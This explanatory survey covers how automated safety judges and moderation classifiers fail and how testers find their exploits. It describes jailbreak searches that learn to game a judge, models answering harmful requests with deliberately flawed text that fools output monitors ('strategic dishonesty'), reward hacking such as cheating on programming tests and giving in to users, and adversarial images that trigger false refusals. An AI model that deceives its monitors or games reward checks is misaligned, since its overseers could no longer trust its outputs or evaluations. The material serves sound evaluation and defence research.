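*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, compared four automated judges (Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier) with human annotators. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, using five prompting methods that ranged from plain requests to automated searches. Annotators rated the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

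The prompting methods differ in how they use a judge's feedback. Plain requests use none. Best-of-n sampling tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, so it collects false positives through repetition alone. Another method uses the judge's score as a reward throughout its search, so it can learn what triggers the judge. Nobody designed any of these methods to fool a judge. The paper describes one of them inconsistently, as using a judge's feedback in one place and not using it in another.

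The researchers compared the judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. The researchers also calculated a ranking score, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful reply gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's ranking score ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the prompting method.

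Those two extremes came from two versions of the same search. JailJudge scored 0.64 on replies from the version without judge feedback and 0.48 on replies from the version with it. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only one judge and one model. Plain requests, which involve no search, were also among the hardest cases for that model.

The researchers also followed several searches from start to finish, and neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently. A search learning to exploit a judge should have raised that judge's scores. Every reply in the study had been flagged by another judge before people saw it, which may have hidden such a rise. Even so, the audit is better evidence that the judges were unreliable than that the searches had learned to exploit them.

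### Correcting the success rate

Safety testers usually report the share of harmful requests for which a judge flagged at least one reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts this figure for false positives:

corrected success rate = measured success rate × precision

Suppose one method gets a flagged reply for 90 percent of requests, but only 20 percent of those replies are harmful. Its corrected rate is 18 percent. Another method has a measured rate of 50 percent, but 60 percent of its flagged replies are harmful, so its corrected rate is higher, at 30 percent. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-n sampling had the highest measured rate and the lowest corrected rate.

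This formula underestimates a method's success when the method has produced several flagged replies to the same request, because only one of them has to be harmful. If each flag is correct or incorrect independently of the others, the earlier formula for repeated tries applies. With a precision of 20 percent, the chance that at least one flagged reply is harmful is 20 percent for one flag, 67 percent for five and 89 percent for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Since a classifier's errors tend to cluster, ten flags on near-copies of one refusal would be much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

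A search guided by a judge can increase harmful output even when the judge overstates the success rate. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) had people check the flagged replies from such a search. The success rate was lower than the judge's scores indicated, but there was still a real increase in harmful output.

### Why adding judges didn't help

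Testers might hope that several judges would correct each other's mistakes. In the audit, the average of the four judges' scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings. The researchers also measured how far the judges agreed on each reply:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call the reply harmful. A unanimous verdict gives 1, a three-to-one split gives about 0.19, and an even split gives 0. On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

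The fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent on replies that the other three had all judged wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have been about as accurate on these replies as on any others. A reply found by searching for one judge's false positives will therefore often be a false positive for the other judges too.

Average accuracy rose to 70 percent when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best. Part of this gain may be luck, because they appear to have used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement. A benchmark limited to easy cases is also a weaker test of subtle harms.

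### How far the audit's result extends

The audit's near-chance accuracy applies only to replies that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged. People labelled only those replies because checking every one would have cost too much. This filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges tend to classify correctly.

Suppose a test produces 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 are obvious refusals and 1,000 look suspicious. A judge that is right on 99 percent of the refusals and 55 percent of the suspicious replies has an overall accuracy of about 95 percent. For a search, the 55 percent matters more than the overall accuracy, because only flagged replies count as successes. But testing judges only on replies that StrongREJECT flagged is unfair to judges that tend to make the same mistakes, because those mistakes are overrepresented in the sample. The sample also leaves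 out harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the corrected success rates don't account for them.

The paper also contains several numerical slips:

- It gives the number of labelled replies as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.
- It describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent. These percentages are the wrong way round.
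- It gives the judges' average accuracy on all 100 requests as 57 percent in the text and 53 percent in a caption.

With the swapped percentages corrected, people considered 78 percent of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample to be wrong. That is a high error rate for a single judge, but the sample was not random, so the figure shouldn't be taken as the usual error rate of StrongREJECT's flags.

Other studies from 2026 found that automated judges agreed better with people. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two authors labeled 240 replies, deliberately including many on which automated judges disagreed. On the 132 replies that were clearly safe or clearly harmful, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78 percent) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77 percent). The other 108 were ambiguous or only partly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, so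 some of the judges' apparent errors may come from such borderline replies.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a group of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 replies and found 89 percent agreement. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones, so in this test they mostly undercounted harm. These rates imply that about 41 percent of the replies were harmful and that precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful, was about 96 percent. If only 5 percent of the replies had been harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of 64 percent. A tester who corrects a success rate therefore needs to measure precision on the replies from that test.

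### Answers that only sound harmful

A reply can comply with a harmful request and still be useless to the person who made it. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or wouldn't work in practice. They call this "strategic dishonesty", and it fooled every output-only monitor they tested.

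The behaviour varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, for no apparent reason. More capable models produced more convincing fakes. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its text, detected the fakes reliably. The researchers checked the probes on tasks with answers they could verify. This method requires access to the model's internals.

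Whether an answer that gives false instructions for a crime counts as a false positive depends on the policy. A rule against appearing to help with a crime covers it, but a rule against giving people dangerous abilities may not. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated compliance and were told to ignore whether the content would work, so a judge could match their labels perfectly and still overstate the danger. If such a judge rewarded a search for prompts, a fake answer would count as a success, and finding a prompt that produces a real one would earn no extra reward.

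### Deliberate false alarms

People can also cause false positives on purpose to block others' content. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless images in ways that people would not notice but that led moderation classifiers to reject them. These classifiers check an image and a written request before passing them to a chatbot. Across four such classifiers, the altered images triggered a rejection in up to 84 percent of tests with simulated users.

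An altered image can harm someone other than the person who altered it. Shi and colleagues imagine a competitor who posts altered but ordinary-looking pictures of pets or landscapes online. Someone downloads one, uploads it to an image-editing service with an innocent request, and gets a message that the picture breaks the rules on violence or sexual content. The researchers could also influence which rule the classifier flagged.

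The experiment assumes full access to the classifier's weights, which is realistic for models that anyone can download but much less so for a company's private system. The tests show that the weakness exists, but not that anyone has exploited it against a real service.

### What false positives cost users

When safety testing wrongly flags harmless prompts, training on them can make a chatbot refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each search and trained a chatbot to refuse them. If some of those prompts were harmless, like the one about jackets, this training teaches the chatbot to refuse needlessly. Its scores on six general tests barely changed, but such tests can miss an increase in refusals, as in the Qwen3Guard experiment.

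Measured success rates can also lead developers to choose overly strict defences. Hong and colleagues tested a crude filter that checks replies against a list of forbidden phrases. On six commercial and hosted models, it cut harmful replies from 26.5 to 2.7 percent, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 89.2 to 28.6 percent. A more selective defence, which handles each request according to its apparent intent and risk, cut harmful replies from 37.9 to 6.9 percent on five smaller models. It lowered accuracy by only 4 points, though scores on harder tests of following instructions fell by 10 to 12 points. A developer who looked only at the harmful replies would have preferred the phrase list.

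For a user, a false positive can mean a deleted post, a refused request or a warning on their account. The burden is heavier for people whose dialect or identity raises their scores. Rewording a post doesn't help someone who can't tell what triggered the classifier. Shi and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms erode trust, and that frustrated users may turn off safety filters where they can, losing protection against harmful content.

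## How exploits are found and confirmed

A moderation classifier's harm score doesn't show whether it is correct, so testers have to search for exploits deliberately. Their methods depend on what they can access. An outsider can usually only send text to the classifier and read the score. A platform's staff also have labelled posts, and anyone with the model itself can read its internal activations.

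### Test suites

A tester who sees only a classifier's scores can still test it on texts whose correct labels aren't in doubt. HateCheck, an English test suite for hate speech released in December 2020, contains 3,728 such texts. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports that the suite has 29 tests, which its developers chose by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from non-governmental organisations. Eighteen tests each cover one way of expressing hate, such as plain statements of contempt for a group, threats, swearing or altered spelling. The other 11 contain acceptable text that resembles hate, such as quotations of hateful statements that the writer condemns.

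The tester scores every text and calculates a separate error rate for each test. A classifier that reacts only to hostile wording will do well on the contemptuous texts and badly on the quotations, so the separate rates show which distinction it hasn't learned. An overall figure would hide this. HateCheck tested four models, and Perspective was the most accurate, at 77 percent. But 69 percent of the texts are hateful, so flagging everything would have been 69 percent accurate. Perspective classified 90 percent of the hateful texts correctly, but only 48 percent of the acceptable ones.

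Language models still had trouble with quotations. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates of 94 percent for Llama 3, 85 percent for Flan-T5 and 77 percent for Mistral on that test, although Llama 3 missed only 5 percent of hateful texts with slurs. Newer models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), Wang and Song tested four current language models from Chinese companies. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 quotations (16 percent).

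A test suite misses any weakness that nobody wrote a test for. Vidgen and colleagues point out that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A good result also means less if developers have trained on the suite. In *Checking HateCheck* (2022), Luz de Araujo and Roth found that such training helped mainly on closely related tests, while performance on other hate speech data fell.

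### Pairs that differ in one feature

A paired test compares two texts that differ only in a feature the policy ignores. If the classifier's verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, and the tester knows this without labelling either text. Dixon and colleagues tested this way, using sentences with interchangeable identity terms.

Wang and Song took 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful, and filled each with the names of seven groups. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful text and its accuracy on acceptable text.

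| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% |

The least accurate model was the most consistent, so accuracy alone would have given a tester no hint of the problem. To find out which groups the errors affected, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group:

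excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

A template counts as 1 toward the excess error for women if a model gets it wrong only for women, and as 0 if the model gets it wrong for every group. On hateful templates, the excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. In its explanations, Hy4 often described hostility to women as "personal dislike" but treated the same words about another group as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but chance could explain either reduction.

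The same calculation can show that an apparent bias has another cause. GLM flagged 10.4 percent of acceptable texts about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On matched templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Much of the original difference therefore came from the choice of texts.

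These sentences are short, artificial and in English, and real posts give a model more context. A paired test also examines only the feature that the tester thought to change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the choice of features to test in reward models. It used 50 scored pairs of answers to generate possible reasons for the scores, then tested those reasons with altered answers. Six candidate reasons remained, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

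### People writing against a live model

People can find weaknesses that nobody has listed. Vidgen and colleagues trained 20 annotators to write texts that a classifier would misclassify, and showed them its predictions as they worked. The researchers trained the first classifier on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries. After each round, they trained a new classifier on data that included the latest texts, and the annotators tried to fool that one.

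From the second round on, annotators produced half of the entries by making small edits that reversed a text's correct label, such as turning an attack on a group into a denial of the attack. They made these edits without seeing the classifier's outputs.

| Round | Texts | All errors | Acceptable texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
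| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The paper's prose swaps the last two columns, but only this version fits the number of hateful and acceptable texts in the first round.

The error rate halved, and the retrained classifiers also did better on HateCheck. The fall is an imprecise measure of progress because the annotators became more skilled, which would have raised the rate, and the edits written without feedback may have lowered it. The rate barely changed between the last two rounds, when annotators could still fool the classifier with more than a quarter of their texts. Across the rounds where annotators recorded the type of hate, the classifiers missed 18 percent of threats and 46 percent of texts with implied hostility.

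Some apparent exploits were annotators' mistakes. In the first round, a second annotator checked every text, and experts reviewed 1,011 doubtful ones and discarded 385. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original text that had fooled the classifier. Their agreement fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. As the texts became subtler, it was less clear whether the classifier had made an error.

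Annotators on a small team also have writing habits. In the second round, they kept reusing the same sentence with different groups swapped in, until the researchers banned templates. A classifier performed substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work it hadn't been trained on, because it had partly learned how particular people write. A new team would probably have found other weaknesses.

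### Automated search with a reward for variety

A program can try far more texts than 20 people can, but it tends to repeat itself even more. Once a search finds something that earns a high reward, it can keep earning that reward with near-copies. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* describes an objective that OpenAI researchers designed to prevent this. Each series of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave starts from a particular goal and an example prompt. In outline,

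reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the difference term only to later ones. The difference is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the terms are multiplied, a successful copy of an earlier attempt earns almost nothing. If they were added, it would still earn a reward for its success. In the full version, before comparing prompts, the researchers removed the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflects its topic, so that reusing one tactic on a new subject would earn little.

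The table compares this version with two simpler methods. Success means OpenAI's Moderation API flagged the chatbot's reply, and a variety of 0 means the prompts were almost identical.

| Method | Success | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Training for success, with only a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 |
| Training with the full objective | 79% | 0.14 |

The full objective produced much more variety but somewhat less success, although results differed considerably between runs. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) run a search on Perspective's scores and can encourage variety by reducing the score of any find above a set level, which pushes the search elsewhere. According to *Active Attacks*, even searches that reward variety tend to settle on a few easy finds unless developers update the target between rounds.

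### Adding labelled data

With labelled posts, a tester can look for the shortcut behind an error. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the tester to guess the shortcut first. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as frequent use of "you". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps patterns that are strongly linked to a label both in one part of the data and in another part held back for checking.

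A classifier may not use a pattern even if that pattern is correlated with a label in its training data. One experiment tested two classifiers that judged whether one sentence followed from another. One pattern raised the odds of a particular label tenfold in the training data, but neither classifier relied on it.

UNMASK looks at examples where a suspected pattern is present but points to the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will make more errors on these examples. If the errors do increase, a language model edits a text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second model checks the edit. The tester then measures how much the classifier's output changes. The result is a list of named shortcuts with an estimated effect for each.

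Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on online comments labeled for toxicity, using classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two older neural networks. The method found ten patterns, and removing them changed both classifiers' scores. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, covering six of the eight identities that people had marked in the data. A simpler method that counted single words found only insults and none of the identities.

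Another of the ten patterns was derogatory language, which is part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing it may make the comment less toxic, so the classifier may be right to lower the score. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the correct label was unchanged in 94.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first stages to comparisons of chatbot answers about safety. Apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared. A judge trained on such data could easily learn to prefer apologies, as several LLM judges do.

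UNMASK can't find shortcuts based on tone or topic, because nobody can write those as a simple true-or-false program. It also misses exploits that depend on unfamiliar content, because it can't find patterns that are missing from the labelled data. When several patterns occur together, it removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate what each one does alone.

### Reading the reward model's activations

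A model can give two answers the same score for different reasons, and its internal activations may show the difference. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to find exploits and to stop a model from learning them. It targets a general reward model, which stays fixed throughout.

A language model called the Hacker learns to write answers with high rewards. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations just before the final score. It outputs a number A from 0 (probably exploited) to 1 (probably earned). The Hacker's objective, which its training tries to make as large as possible, is

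reward + λ log A − β × KL

Log A is 0 when A is 1 and becomes strongly negative as A approaches 0, so the Hacker loses reward for answers that look exploited. λ scales this penalty, and the KL term keeps the answers close to the starting model's language. Training alternates between the two networks, and the Auditor is also trained on earlier answers it missed.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds of answer. For earned reward, the researchers use answers that people preferred, after checking them with a separate measure for each task. Finding exploited reward is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-reward answers may really be good. The researchers choose examples with a suspicion score:

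suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer beats the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares directions inside the reward model. It is 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred one does, and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Suppose the rejected answer gets a reward of 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the suspicion is 0.2. If C is 0.1, the suspicion is 1.8, because the Hacker's answer got its high reward for reasons that have little to do with what people preferred.

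In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model with a gated reward:

gated reward = reward × A^γ

The Auditor's average output, A, was 0.89 for 500 genuine answers and 0.21 for 500 exploitative ones, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model itself barely separated the two groups, with average rewards of 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. With γ = 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

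The researchers tested three language models on three problems: giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, writing needlessly long answers, and cheating on programming tests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
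| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Passes held-out programming tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Gating removed most of the bad behaviour and kept nearly all the benefit of training, and the same pattern held for the other two models. The remaining cheating rate of 18.4 percent is still almost five times the rate before training. The cheating rates depend on GPT-4's judgments, but the held-out programming tests do not depend on a judge.

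The Auditor's accuracy is less certain. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of genuine answers and missed 5 to 9 percent of exploits. They also report an average ranking score of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. That score is too low to fit those error rates, so the two results must come from different sets of answers. The 500 genuine answers came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples, which may have made that test easier.

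Because the direction C helped to choose the training examples, the Auditor might have learned only to measure C. The researchers tested this on answers for which C was misleading. The Auditor's ranking score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while the score of a detector based directly on C fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

An Auditor can still miss kinds of exploit that it hasn't seen. Auditors trained on flattery and tested on length, or the reverse, did fairly well, with ranking scores of 0.75 to 0.77. The scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test involved cheating on programs.

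### What moderation would require

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on general reward models but not on moderation. To use it with a harm score, developers would need access to the classifier's activations and a version of the classifier that stays fixed during training. They could use 1 minus the harm score as the reward to keep it from being negative, since multiplying a negative reward by a small A would shrink the penalty.

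They would also need pairs of harmful and harmless replies to the same message to get the direction that C measures. The Hacker would try to write harmful text that gets low harm scores, and people would have to read enough of it to confirm that the exploits were real.

Even then, the method can miss failures that come from the preference data itself, as Beigi and colleagues note. If annotators wrongly labelled friendly remarks in African American English as offensive, the classifier's internal direction would contain the same mistake, and the Auditor could treat a reward based on it as earned. The Auditor would also have no basis for reducing the reward for a needless refusal, because such a refusal really is harmless.

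Another method that uses a model's internals needs less training. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find neurons in a reward model that respond to a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, and suppress them. By changing less than 2 percent of the neurons, they reduced several biases without making the model worse overall. But the tester has to name each bias first, so the method can locate only shortcuts the tester already suspects.

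### Why a search can't certify its own finds

An automated search uses a program's score to decide whether it has found an exploit, but that score can't be used to show that the score itself is wrong. To confirm a missed violation, a program can check that the classifier gave the text a low harm score, but checking that the text breaks the policy requires something more accurate than the classifier.

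A slower, more capable model may be more accurate than the classifier, and a tester can run it on a few thousand texts even if a platform couldn't run it on every post. But if the search earns a reward whenever the two models disagree, it will collect the slower model's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Adding a third model has the same drawback.

The OpenAI experiment shows how hard such a disagreement can be to interpret. When the search was trained only for success, the Moderation API classified 96 percent of attempts as successful. A second grader, which checked whether the chatbot had done the specific thing named in the goal, classified none as successful. The automated scores aren't enough to tell whether the moderation classifier was wrong or the replies were harmful in some other way, which is possible because this search wasn't rewarded for meeting the goal. *Diverse and Effective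 Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a search can succeed by exploiting the grader, and calls this an open problem.

Confirming an exploit is easier in programming, where held-out tests can show whether a program works. Corbo and colleagues argue that nobody can specify social and ethical norms precisely enough for a standard algorithm to check, so they asked psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies from their search. The experts found these replies more toxic than those from the comparison methods, which is good evidence that the search had found more than Perspective's false positives. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly warns that using language models to evaluate one another can add uncertainty unless people or real tasks provide a check.

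### Confirming a suspected exploit

A tester may suspect that a classifier underrates threats written as stories. A few low scores don't confirm this, because the stories may no longer contain a threat, the classifier may miss many threats in any form, or the scores may be low by chance.

The tester can start by checking that the content kept its meaning. This requires a person to compare each original threat with the version rewritten as a story. If the story no longer threatens anybody, a lower score is correct. In the UNMASK audit, 6 of 100 edits changed the correct label even though a language model had approved them. A similar error rate could explain a small change in scores, but not a large one.

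Testers can easily decide which finds to examine first by scoring them with a second classifier that played no part in the search. If it gives the stories high scores, the first classifier has probably made a mistake. If both give low scores, the tester has learned less, because classifiers often share errors. On HateCheck, Wang and Song's four models all misclassified the same 26 texts, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors had been independent within each test. Nearly all of these texts abused individuals or groups without special protection. The models labeled them hate speech, but HateCheck's definition excludes such abuse, so the models were consistently applying a different policy. Agreement also means little when each classifier is unreliable, like the LLM judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which on average did only slightly better than a coin flip.

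Human raters have to decide whether the content breaks the policy. They should have the written policy in front of them and shouldn't know the harm scores, which texts the tester suspects, or how the texts were produced. Mixing in harmless stories and ordinary threats keeps raters from guessing what answer the tester expects. Several people should rate each text separately. If they disagree about many texts, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did in the later rounds, the policy may be unclear, and the tester can't yet say the classifier is wrong.

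The raters also have to apply the policy that the classifier is supposed to enforce. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviews 76 papers on safety testing, notes that researchers often don't spell out what counts as harmful. Two safety classifiers can disagree about a reply just because only one covers misinformation. If the raters use a broader policy than the classifier does, the tester will report differences in scope as exploits.

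Finally, the pattern has to recur in new examples. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, the classifier misses 28 percent of violating posts. Suppose a search tries 1,000 kinds of rewording on five violating posts each, and none of them has any effect. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five posts get through is 0.28⁵, or about 0.0017. On average, the search will still turn up one or two rewordings that seem to work every time. Nearly all such flukes would fail a second test that requires at least nine of ten new violating posts to get through, because the chance of that happening by luck is less than 1 in 10,000.

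To check whether stories evade the classifier, the tester could collect 50 new threats on various subjects, preferably from people who didn't write the first batch, and rewrite each one as a story. Suppose the classifier misses 14 of the originals and 35 of the stories, and blind raters find that four of the stories are no longer threats. Even if all four were among the 35, the classifier would still have missed 31 of the 46 real threats, or 67 percent, compared with 28 percent of the originals. That would confirm an exploit, and developers could study the 31 missed threats to see what they need to repair.

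## How gaming a learned classifier differs from gaming fixed rules

A trained classifier, like a list of banned words, stays the same until somebody updates it. Its weights don't change between retrainings, and it usually gives the same post the same score every time. An exploit that works against either system keeps working at least until the next update.

The conditions in a fixed rule are easier to read than those in a learned classifier. The owner of a banned-word list can compare it with the policy line by line and notice, for instance, that it covers threats in English but not in Spanish. A classifier's conditions are implicit in its weights. The toy word filter described earlier had few enough weights to read, but a real filter of that type can have hundreds of thousands, and in a neural network no single weight corresponds to a condition.

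A learned classifier can also give an optimiser more detailed feedback than a fixed rule. A post either contains a banned word or doesn't, so a failed attempt gives no hint of how close it came. With a classifier, an edit might lower the harm score from 0.95 to 0.90, and a search program can build on that small improvement. Most of this difference disappears when the optimiser sees only whether a post stayed up, as ordinary users do.

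### From hand-written rules to learned spam filters

Email filtering moved from rules to statistics in the early 2000s. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months on hand-written rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the other mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives.

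A rule with those error rates would do badly on the hypothetical platform described earlier, where 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the policy. It would catch 797 of the violating posts but also flag 1,188 acceptable ones, so its precision would be 40 percent.

Graham then built a filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It gives every token a spam probability:

token's spam probability = share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of other mail containing it)

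In a second essay, Graham (2002) supposes that "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 others. Its spam probability is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. For each new message, the filter takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

message's spam probability = P / (P + Q)

P is the product of the fifteen probabilities, and Q is the product of one minus each probability. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 would by themselves give a combined probability of 0.9997.

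The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives, though it was tested on only one person's mail. It also found signs of spam that few people would have thought to write down, such as the HTML code for bright red, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic word. This is a clear example of a learned proxy, since the colour of a message doesn't make it spam.

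Graham's filter also counts evidence that a message is legitimate. A token that is rare in spam lowers the message's estimated probability of being spam, so one suspicious word needn't get an ordinary message blocked. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, observed that the only two ways past a statistical filter are to add good tokens or to use fewer bad ones. Adding good tokens doesn't work against a banned-word list, because other text can't cancel a match.

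Disguising bad tokens can defeat a list of banned words, but it worked badly against Graham's filter. The filter gave one drug's name a spam probability of 0.9848 and a common misspelling of it 0.9998, because hardly anyone except spammers used the misspelling. A new misspelling could still help the first spammers to use it, until the filter learned it.

Graham thought that spammers were likely to get past a statistical filter only by rewriting the whole message in neutral language, and that this was too much work for most of them. Their software couldn't do it for them: "It would take AI to do that." Language models can now rewrite a message in seconds, so statistical filters have lost that protection. Rewriting can still reduce a spammer's sales if the neutral message is less persuasive.

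### What feedback is worth to a spammer

Graham was judging the tricks that spammers were using at the time. In their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how successful a more systematic spammer could be. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, the type Graham used. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all its weights together to fit the labels, much like the toy filter.

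Both filters flagged 10 percent of the mail that users had labelled legitimate, though some of those messages were probably mislabelled spam. The table shows how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made spam look worse | Made spam look worse |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
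| Best informed guess, no feedback | 112 | 149 |
| After about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| After about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to spam backfired because so much spam already contained them. Informed guesses about which words to add worked without any feedback from the filters, and extensive probing cut the number of words needed by a further 74 percent for one filter and 94 percent for the other.

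The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than the naive Bayes filter but was much easier to exploit by probing. Its most innocent-looking feature moved a typical blocked message 63 percent of the way to getting through, compared with 13 percent for the naive Bayes filter. A developer who compared the two only on ordinary mail would have chosen the maximum entropy filter, despite its greater weakness to probing.

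Probing a filter is more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to reach 10 million inboxes, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. By that reasoning, a classifier that screens an entire social network is an especially attractive target.

Software companies disagreed about how serious the problem was, and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that their opinions seemed to depend on what they sold. Makers of statistical filters said padding hardly worked, while makers of other filters said it did. In Graham-Cumming's own test, only 0.04 percent of spam padded with random words got through. Padding worked when the sender could learn which messages had arrived, but finding a small set of useful words took 10,000 messages to a single user.

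Spammers can also influence the training of a filter that learns from incoming mail, whereas their messages can't change a fixed list of banned words. In one experiment that Graham-Cumming reviews, researchers added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter began to treat those words as suspicious, and its precision fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another.

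However, such attacks can be very inefficient. Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 junk messages, each containing one made-up word, to a filter that retrained itself on every message. Only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through as a result.

### Instagram's banned tags

In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users could still post the banned tags, but searches for them returned nothing. Instagram left other tags searchable but added a warning and links to help. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, who examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what happened after the restrictions.

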